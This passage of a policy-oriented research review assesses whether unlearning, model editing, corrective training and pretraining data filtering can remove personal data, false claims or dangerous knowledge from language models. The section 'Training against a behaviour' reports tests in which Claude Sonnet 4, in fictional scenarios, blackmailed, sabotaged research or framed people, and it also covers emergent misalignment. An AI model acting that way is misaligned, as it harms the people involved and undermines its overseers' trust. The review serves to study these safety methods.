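A company could therefore mislead a regulator by truthfully reporting that it had "unlearned" something, if the two understood the word in different senses. Yoon and colleagues worry mainly about tests that count any failure to answer as successful unlearning. They give the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. The developer could make its model refuse to answer the problems in that data while keeping the mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Under the formal definition, the model should also lose any skill that it would not have had without them. The difference matters for the argument that companies should not profit from unlawfully obtained data, because a developer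 whose model only refuses those problems can still profit from the skill.

Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often enough when the only danger is that someone sees it. If retraining a leading model for comparison costs too much, they say researchers should use the best available substitute and acknowledge it, or claim only that the model no longer discloses the material.

An erasure law needs unlearning in the narrower sense, removing the influence of particular documents, because the right to erasure covers particular personal data. But the forget set must then include every page that gives the woman's address. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two meanings coincide when the forget set includes every relevant example, so much of the work of honouring her request is finding those pages.

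Under the narrower meaning, a developer may be able to meet the definition without changing the model, because a model that never memorised a document may behave almost identically to one retrained without it. This supports the view of Divija Kota, a Microsoft manager, that companies may leave a model alone when tests show no memorisation or leak, but the argument depends on how good those tests are.

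A law on dangerous knowledge needs the broader meaning, because removing three papers on toxic gases achieves little if the model has learned the same chemistry from textbooks. Neither meaning helps the schoolteacher. His forget set is empty, so a model that has unlearned nothing already meets the formal definition.

### What the early benchmarks measured

Three benchmarks published in 2024 shaped much of the research. TOFU contains about 4,000 questions and answers on fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. MUSE does much the same with BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. WMDP uses expert-written questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An unlearning method does well on it if it lowers a model's score on these questions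 while preserving the model's general knowledge.

Only some benchmarks can test the formal aim, because the test needs a retrained model for comparison. *SHRED* (2026) lists TOFU, MUSE and a newer suite called Hubble as supplying one, while RWKU, which covers knowledge of real people, does not. WMDP also lacks one, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of suppressed capability. They also found that several later studies used TOFU without its retrained model and just counted missing answers.

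Another weakness of TOFU and MUSE is that researchers add the material by fine-tuning shortly before they remove it, and the "retrained" model repeats only that fine-tuning. A home address from a website enters a model during pretraining, often long before anyone complains. Yu and colleagues found that the time since learning changes both how fast a model forgets and what else it loses, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to a case like this.

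*Hubble* (2025) tests the harder situation. Its developers inserted test texts into the pretraining data of their models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. They then tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on copyrighted and private material. None of the methods reduced a model's knowledge of the inserted texts to that of a model never trained on them while keeping its other abilities intact. This is the most relevant evidence for web data, but it covers only three methods, and newer ones have appeared since.

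### The best recent results

Di Gennaro and colleagues published some of the most encouraging results in June 2026. Their method, MASC, compares each word of the text to be forgotten with the words the model would otherwise most likely choose. It lowers the original word's probability only while that word is clearly more likely than the alternatives, and it stops once this is no longer true for most of the text.

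This stopping rule gives a modest guarantee that covers only the exact wording of the forgotten passage. Suppose the passage has 20 tokens, and for at least 18 of them the model gives the original token a probability of at most one half. The chance that it reproduces the whole passage from the original prompt is then at most one half to the 18th power, or about 1 in 262,000. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not directly control paraphrases.

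The table shows their MUSE scores for models with 7 billion weights. On the forgotten texts, the aim is to match the retrained model's score, not to reach zero.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | After MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: exact reproduction of forgotten text | 99.7 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| Books: knowledge of forgotten text | 47.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| Books: knowledge of retained text | 69.1 | 68.7 | 65.3 |
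| News: exact reproduction of forgotten text | 57.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 |
| News: knowledge of forgotten text | 66.5 | 32.6 | 19.4 |
| News: knowledge of retained text | 54.9 | 55.3 | 23.1 |

On the books, MASC left the model with very close to the retrained model's knowledge of the forgotten text and removed little else. It took 65 seconds on a single chip, while the other methods took about 5 to 44 minutes. On the news articles, however, it destroyed more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO without protection for retained data wrecked the model in both tests, leaving it with a score of zero on every measure.

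After MASC, the model reproduced the original wording far less often than the retrained model did. The woman would be glad of this, but it is a discrepancy under the formal definition, because a model that had never read the text would sometimes produce a similar phrase. On TOFU, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction, as the model still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of about 0.33 after MASC, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model.

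Unlearning may do less damage to the other knowledge of larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that the larger ones kept more of their other knowledge after unlearning, while all sizes forgot roughly the same amount. The largest model they compared had 7 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

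A broader comparison from November 2026 is less favourable. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) judged eleven methods on TOFU by whether the model forgot the targeted material, whether it kept its other knowledge, whether outsiders were unable to tell what it had forgotten, and whether the developer had evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests. Seven removed the targeted material thoroughly, but only one of these kept enough of the model's other knowledge, and outsiders could tell from that model's answers what it had forgotten.

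Tiwary and colleagues improved these results with an addition that can be used with any of the eleven. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it raised the average scores for forgetting and for retention from about 0.75 to about 0.90. However, the resulting system uses the original model to draft each answer. Software compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the draft, and rejects it if it seems to draw on the forgotten data. The company must therefore keep running the original model, whose weights contain the woman's address. In effect, this is an output filter, and an authority that had ordered removal should not accept it.

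### Hundreds of requests

Most tests remove everything at once, but people send erasure requests one at a time, and fulfilling each one changes the weights. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 successive requests on models with up to 14 billion weights. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate 600 artificial texts containing personal details, passages in the style of copyrighted work, and harmful content such as rumours. After checking the texts, they fine-tuned a reference model on only the texts it was meant to keep.

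Each method's score measures how closely its model's performance matches the reference model's. A score of 1 means identical performance, and 0.7 means that performance differs by 30% in either direction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy on school mathematics as a check on general ability.

| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Retention, 60 requests | Forgetting, 300 requests | Retention, 300 requests | Mathematics, 300 requests |
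|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 51% |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on retained data | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57% |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59% |

Gradient ascent ruined the model within 60 requests. One reason is that many requests share phrases such as "my name is" or "lives at", and a method that repeatedly suppresses these phrases eventually stops the model from using ordinary language. FIT, the method the researchers propose, skips repeated phrases, uses gentler methods for texts the model depends on heavily, and changes only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for each request.

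FIT shows that a model can still work after hundreds of unlearning requests, and on the 14-billion-weight model its forgetting score after 300 was 0.89. But that model's mathematics accuracy was 74%, compared with 85% for the reference model. Even where it scored better, the model differed measurably from the retrained one, and a popular chatbot could receive far more than 300 requests. The researchers also consider that someone might flood a company with requests in order to break its model. A company that promises unlearning on demand would have to guard against this.

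A method's performance on single unlearning requests is a poor guide to its performance over many. Xu and colleagues report in their survey that PISCES, which edits the parts of a model linked to a concept, was more precise and more durable than competing methods, but in the FIT experiments it scored zero after 60 requests.

### Whether forgotten material comes back

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold most of what it needs to produce it. Recovery tests measure how much returns with reworded questions, further training or routine compression of the weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied such tests to six unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights that originally scored 78.9% on the material to be forgotten. Gradient ascent with a penalty for retained data lowered the score to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings,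 but it returned to about 77% after a brief recovery test.

Some of that rise could be new learning, because this test showed the model the forgotten texts again. But scores also rose, more slowly, in tests that used other texts, which is hard to explain unless the model had kept some of the knowledge. Xu and colleagues also found the model's activations largely intact after a single round of unlearning, even where its answers had worsened.

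The researchers sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether the knowledge can return and whether the rest of the model is damaged. Forgetting was usually either reversible or so damaging that the model also lost its general abilities. They found one case of apparently permanent forgetting with little other damage, so the goal does not seem impossible, but a regulator cannot base a rule on a single case.

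A fair recovery test needs a control. If the woman's address reappears after further training, the tester should run the same test on a model that was never trained on it. Only the difference between the two models' results can count as a failure of unlearning. The survey recommends such controls and warns that, without them, testers may mistake text produced by the test itself for recovered knowledge.

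Some newer methods hold up better. FIT's unlearning survived better than its competitors' in two of four recovery tests and was competitive in the other two. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method called UNDO. The developer first unlearns the material, then damages a copy of the model by adding random noise to its weights, and trains this copy to imitate the unlearned model. The copy relearns the behaviour it is shown but is less likely to inherit material that unlearning hid without removing. On WMDP, this consistently made unlearning harder to reverse. UNDO takes considerably more compute than ordinary unlearning, though a company that already trains smaller models by imitation could add it with little extra compute.

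### Memorised data

The evidence supports using unlearning to suppress memorised data inside a model's weights. It can make a model much less likely to repeat a passage, as MASC did with the books, and unlike an output filter, it carries over to copies of the weights. It does not yet meet a legal duty to remove data, because the methods tested on pretraining data did not meet their target and knowledge often came back in recovery tests.

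The risk that someone recovers the address is greater when the model's weights are open. If the model is closed, people who can only ask it questions cannot retrain it, so the woman mostly needs the address to stay hidden when they ask unusual questions. The developer also has to test the model again after compressing or updating it, because either could undo the correction. If the weights are open, anyone can train the model further, so unlearning that a short training run can reverse gives her little protection.

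The address may also survive outside the weights. Many chatbots now keep notes on past conversations. The survey describes an audit in which researchers planted artificial secrets in such records and then deleted the original entries. Summaries of the conversations remained, and in the worst case about a fifth of the secrets still leaked. Deleting the summaries too stopped the leaks. A company that unlearns the woman's address should therefore also search its chatbot's stored notes.

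### Dangerous knowledge

A forget set is harder to define for dangerous knowledge than for erasure, but the results of unlearning are easier to judge. Unlearning succeeds if the model cannot help someone make a weapon and if restoring the ability is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Nobody needs to show that the model exactly matches a retrained one, so the impossibility result is less of an obstacle here than it is for erasure.

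Judging by test scores, a developer can weaken one ability without ruining related ones, at least when the boundary between them is clear. According to the survey, one recent method reduced a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 35.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The model kept at least 95% of its general knowledge score. In another study the survey covers, researchers applied unlearning to a fifth of the software tools that a model had learned to use. Its performance with those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its performance with the others stayed at about 73.

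The boundary is not clear for toxic chemistry, and a low test score is weak evidence of safety because WMDP measures answers to exam questions, not what a person could do with the model's help. The need for methods that use more compute, such as UNDO, also shows that ordinary unlearning on WMDP leaves abilities that can return. Unlearning is a sensible extra safeguard for a model with filters and monitoring, but it is not enough to justify publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

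### Results that would justify relying on it

Legislators could treat unlearning as removal if it passed a test based on the formal definition. For memorised data, a developer could add 1,000 invented addresses to one model's pretraining data and leave them out of several other models' data. After unlearning, the first model should give out the addresses no more often than the other models do. Its answers to other questions should differ from the other models' answers no more than those models' answers differ from one another. The same should hold after recovery tests on all the models, after thousands of successive unlearning requests, and for models trained on the data in a different order. Someone other than the developer would have to run the test on a model close in size to those in commercial use.

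A model that has unlearned dangerous knowledge should be compared with one whose developers filtered the subject out of the data before training. A regulator could accept unlearning in place of retraining if skilled testers, across repeated attempts, needed as much expertise, data and computing to restore the knowledge in the unlearned model as to teach it to the filtered one.

No published method has passed either test. Until one does, a company's statement that it has unlearned the data should not be enough to satisfy a law that requires removal. Unlearning could reasonably count, alongside filters, under a law that accepts suppression.

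## Whether a targeted fix holds beyond the case it was made for

Unlearning cannot replace a wrong answer with the right one, so developers can try model editing when a chatbot gets someone's date of birth wrong. If a model threatens people, they can try further training to make it behave better without making it forget what a threat is. Both methods start from a limited set of examples, so the fix may fail on other cases or change answers that nobody complained about.

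### How an edit changes the weights

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the two best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, in 2022. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) classes both as "locate-then-edit" methods, which assume that particular weights hold a particular fact. To find those weights, researchers scramble the model's representation of a name until it gets the answer wrong. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the correct answer.

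The edit treats part of that layer, a large grid of weights W, as a store of keys and values. When the model reads a person's name, it computes a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying the key by W gives another list, the value Wk, which later layers use to predict what the text will say about the person. The developer searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the person's key, k\*, produces it. ROME uses this formula:

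W(new) = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, and its role is to keep the edit from disturbing other keys more than necessary. For any other key k, the value moves by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the edited person, s is 1 and the value moves all the way to v\*. If s is 0, the value does not change, and if s is 0.3, it moves by 30% of the full change. MEMIT spreads similar changes over several layers and can write many facts at once.

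A correction about one person may alter answers about another with the same name. The key in the formula depends largely on the name, so a surgeon who shares the schoolteacher's name probably has almost the same key. Output filters on names have a similar defect.

### Testing one correction

Suppose a model generates the claim that X, a schoolteacher, "was convicted of fraud". The developer edits the model so that its answer to "What was X convicted of?" is "Nothing". A tester should then ask several other questions.

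| Question | Right result | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| What was X convicted of? | Nothing | Efficacy |
| Does X have a criminal record? | No | Generalisation |
| The same question in Spanish | No, in Spanish | Generalisation to another language |
| Does X's employer have a convicted fraudster on its staff? | No mention of X | Knock-on facts |
| What was Y, a banker who really did commit fraud, convicted of? | Fraud, as before | Locality |

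Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded versions of those questions. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers as it did before the edit, whether or not the old answer was right. Ren and colleagues use "portability" for knock-on facts and note that many studies leave it out.

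*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME edits hide the old fact rather than erase it, and that the change does not spread to related facts. The edits also depend on a shared mechanism, and ROME could not work around it when the researchers blocked the weights involved. Someone with a copy of the weights might therefore be able to disable many corrections at once. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence that the old fact was removed only as far as tests rule out its remaining influence.

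### Why early results looked better than they were

Early studies reported almost perfect edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew 19,249 questions from existing question collections and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. When they applied one edit at a time and tested it as a user would, the models answered correctly about 39% of the time, while the same edits scored about 96% under the procedure of earlier studies.

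Two features of the older procedure explain most of the gap. One is "teacher forcing", in which the tester gives the model the correct words so far and asks only for the next one. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Pablo", the tester replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" before the model continues, which a real user cannot do.

The other is cutting the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would have added. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", but then said that it ends at noon on April 2nd. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 with 8 billion weights finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. An edited model could likewise say that the schoolteacher has no convictions and then describe his time in prison.

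A single edit may still be good enough to correct a wrong date of birth if the developer tests the result and has a filter ready in case the edit fails. On Llama 3, ROME corrected 69% of the wrong answers and 57% of the answers to reworded questions, and single edits did little damage to unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues tested rewordings but not translations, so their results do not show whether a correction made in English holds in Spanish.

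### What happens after many edits

A developer with many users would have to make corrections one after another. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 9% after 1,000 successive edits. A simple fine-tuning method called FT-M did best, with about 40%, but it changed at least four-fifths of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, changed none of those answers but made only about 2% of the corrections.

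Later edits also undid earlier ones. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 in five batches of 20 questions and retested the first batch after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high and dropped sharply. A correction that worked in January could therefore fail after the developer made edits in February to address other people's complaints, and the developer would not notice without repeating the old tests.

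Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. They edited a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on every fact in a standard test set, one after another, and let it answer freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Knock-on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
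| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit changes a model's weights only in directions that should leave existing knowledge intact. The model kept most of the corrections but lost about two-fifths of its correct answers to unrelated questions, and it rarely applied a correction to related facts. SCR stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. It outperformed every method that changes the weights, but it makes answers slower and protects only people who use a product that includes it. Its store also held the correct facts, whereas a web search may find the wrong page or none.

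Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The researchers divide the size of an edit's push in each direction by the normal variation there. A push of 0.01 changes little where activations normally vary by 10, but it is ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.001. If every edit pushed the same way, 1,000 edits would produce 1,000 times the distortion of one.

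They present this as a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and their data show its limits. A single MEMIT edit exceeded the normal variation in more than 99.9% of directions in each of the six layers they measured. AlphaEdit's figures were almost identical, yet models edited with it held up much better over a long series of edits, so this ratio alone does not predict when a model will break.

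Models that reason at length before answering are harder to edit. On one such model, AlphaEdit's success rate was 46%, compared with 90% for SCR. Ren and colleagues describe edited models whose reasoning returned to the old fact or included a made-up explanation for the new one. If a model were edited to clear the schoolteacher, its answer might include a claim that a court had overturned his conviction, and an employer would still read that he had once been convicted.

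### The best results for editing

Some newer methods do better, within limits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, a method for making several edits about the same subject, which would suit a case where a chatbot makes several false claims about one man. On a Qwen model, RoSE outscored its rivals through 40 successive edits, with an overall score of 64.9%. On a Llama model, it scored 67.3% after 20 edits but 59.2% after 40. AlphaEdit, another newer method, barely harmed mathematical reasoning after 100 edits, while ROME reduced it nearly to zero. Researchers are now testing longer series, including 4,000 edits in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026).

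A model can pass the usual tests and still be damaged. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. Efficacy was still perfect and locality looked fine, so a developer who reported only those two measures could claim that the edits had worked without revealing the damage.

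Anand also found a subtler problem in a model whose exam score had not changed after a cautious form of fine-tuning. Anand gave the model passages that contradicted facts it had learned and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the passage's. This preference varied widely from fact to fact before the edits. Afterwards it varied 36% less, even for facts Anand had not edited, so the model had become worse at judging which documents to rely on. This matters when a chatbot uses search to avoid making false statements about people, because it has to judge which of the pages it finds are reliable.

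### Training against a behaviour

Developers usually correct behaviour by training the model further on examples of what it should do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over to other situations. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time.

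Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

These gains were mostly confined to situations like the training examples. Training on test-like cases did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. They still consider it sensible for some narrow problems, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

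The researchers got better results by training on conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant itself is never tempted, so these examples look quite unlike the test. This training matched the 1% result with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did best overall on the audits. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's published principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

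This is good evidence that teaching reasons can generalise further than teaching a list of right answers, though it comes from one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. But Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues' first approach, training on test-like cases, also failed to improve results on the wider audits.

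The same training can also affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A regulator therefore cannot assume a training set that corrected one company's model will correct another's.

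### Narrow training with wide side effects

The effects of training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour can spread much further than intended. OpenAI describes research in which models that learned to write insecure code, for example, became misaligned more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview, Owain Evans, who studies the effect, suggests that the effects of narrow training in good behaviour may spread similarly.

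These experiments show that a small training set can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. They do not show that ordinary corrections are dangerous, because a developer who corrects a model does not normally mean to train it to misbehave. Still, a developer who trained a model to give false addresses in place of a real one, for instance, should check whether it had become less truthful about other things.

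The format of a correction may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the same information through either documents or chat conversations. The models trained on documents recalled it better and invented less. The researchers suspect that chat examples containing unfamiliar facts can teach a model that the assistant makes things up. If they are right, a developer who uses hundreds of sample conversations to correct false biographies could make the model more likely to invent facts.

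### Ordering one output fixed or a whole class

An order to fix one named output is easy to understand and test. If a court forbids a company to say that X has a fraud conviction, the company knows what to correct and X can recognise a breach. But after an edit, a model can answer the exact question correctly and still repeat the false claim when the question is reworded. The order should therefore cover the claim in any wording or language, and statements that imply it, such as that the school where X works employs a fraudster.

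An order to correct a model's answers should not require the company to edit the model's weights. A single edit may last, but a company that carried out 1,000 such orders by editing could lose the early corrections and damage the model for everyone. It would do better to correct the answers with a filter or a store of verified facts, unless the weights are open, since downloaded copies of the weights would include neither.

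An order covering a whole class could require the company to stop making unsupported criminal accusations against private individuals. This would protect people who have not complained, and one training programme could replace thousands of edits. Kutasov and colleagues' results make such a programme plausible, but they concern a model's conduct in ethical dilemmas, not the accuracy of what it says about private individuals. Someone would have to show that the same approach reduces false accusations.

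A class of errors also needs a clear boundary, because a model that refused to discuss any criminal conviction would make no false accusations but would be useless for questions about real court cases. Compliance would have to be measured as a rate, such as no more than one false accusation in 10,000 answers about people the model knows little about. Even at that rate, the model could still falsely accuse X, so he would also need the right to have his own case fixed.

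The regulator should keep some test cases secret. If the company can train on all of them, a good score may show only that the model was trained on the test. The regulator should also compare the model's general abilities before and after the fix, because a model can score perfectly on efficacy and locality even if it has stopped working.

An order to correct one output does little about dangerous knowledge or behaviour. A company might stop its model from giving one recipe for a toxic gas but not another, or from blackmailing engineers but not from sabotaging their work.

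## What retraining fixes and what it costs

A company that retrains its model without texts on toxic gases should not have to block recipes one by one, because the new model was never trained on them. Researchers have tested this by training pairs of models from random weights, one on a full dataset and the other on the same data without a chosen subject. The results are stronger evidence for retraining as a way to remove knowledge than any so far for unlearning or editing. But the models were small, and a commercial model can cost thousands of times more to train.

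### Models trained without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep weapons-related biology out of some of the models, and tested for it with the biology questions in WMDP. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

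The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. The milder version used a classifier (a small model that sorts texts) to check the documents flagged in the final stage and restore the harmless ones, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

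The filtered models did no better than chance when the test did not let them compare the possible answers side by side. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense or reading. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material through further training on up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protections added after training, but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

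That attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined person. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training texts is the bigger obstacle. The WMDP material, a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every pretraining document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the highest-scoring documents and trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored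 only 8.7 points above guessing, which may explain why the drop was small.

Chen and colleagues also found that filtering with an accurate classifier does not always work. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset. When they used it only to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the retrained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. A regulator should therefore test the retrained model rather than rely on the filter's accuracy.

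In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data, so a history article would lose a paragraph about surgery but keep the rest. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after one seven-thousandth of the training. Removing whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one after about one-thirtieth of the training. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

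Both kinds of filtering worked better on the larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are larger still. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models need wider filtering, since they may learn more from whatever a filter misses. The paper also cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

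### What a retrained model can still do

A model that has never read about a toxic gas may still explain a paper about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. The experiment confirms what Bogen and colleagues argued about a user who pastes a chemistry paper into a chat. A retrained chatbot with web search could find such a paper itself, although a user could also find it by searching the web.

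A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using the summaries. Combined with filtering, it also made the models harder to attack in other ways. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. A company that has retrained its model therefore still needs filters on the product, and it should be more cautious about publishing the weights than it would be based on test scores alone.

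Retraining is also less effective at changing a model's behaviour than at removing its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to insult someone or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a company whose model blackmails people cannot expect to fix the problem by retraining it without stories about blackmail.

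A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject has been filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases from one model's training data. After the same refusal training, that model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. But a model trained without whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

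For the schoolteacher falsely described as a fraudster, none of this helps much, since a new model can invent a new accusation.

### Why deleting one document is not enough

The woman's address may appear in an online directory, a club newsletter and several copies of each. If the developer deletes only the directory page and retrains, the new model can still learn the address from the newsletter or the copies.

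Suppose ten pages in the training data give the same address, and the developer's search has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so in almost one case in five at least one page stays in the data. If 10,000 documents covered a subject, the same search would miss about 200.

Broader filters also remove more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The rest were harmless texts that a model could have learned from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering.

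The documents a filter misses can matter a great deal. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to filter out the Spanish ones, leaving only English. When even a few Spanish stories remained, the models' Spanish improved quickly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher case, using models with 800 million weights and giving the filter no subject labels for half the training data. The filtered models learned the excluded subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

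Some relevant text is in documents that no one would think to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from French phrases scattered through them.

Removing a single address from training data is easier than removing a whole subject. Models tend to memorise text that they see repeatedly, so if an address appears on ten pages, a developer that finds nine of them has probably reduced the risk considerably. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers removed duplicates before training for this reason, and that they also removed sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data. A developer that already filters out such details for every new model can act on another complaint by improving that filter.

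### The price of one training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A very large run might take 10^26. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140 million. With 50,000 chips working at once, it takes about 58 days.

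The speed, price and number of chips are illustrative assumptions. Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent, and a company may own its chips. An authority weighing an order to retrain should ask the company for its own figures and redo the calculation with them. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller runs. The first row also uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token.

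| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model like those of O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 | $32,000 | 19 minutes |
| Large model | 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 6 days |
| Larger model | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million | 17 days |
| Very large model | 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 58 days |

The table leaves out some costs. The developer also has to pay staff, repeat the later training stages, rerun the safety tests and pay for any failed runs. Retraining loses any edits or unlearning applied to the old weights, so the developer must check whether the problems they addressed have returned. The developer also can't use the 50,000 chips to train a better model while they are rebuilding the old one.

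### The legal deadline and the next model

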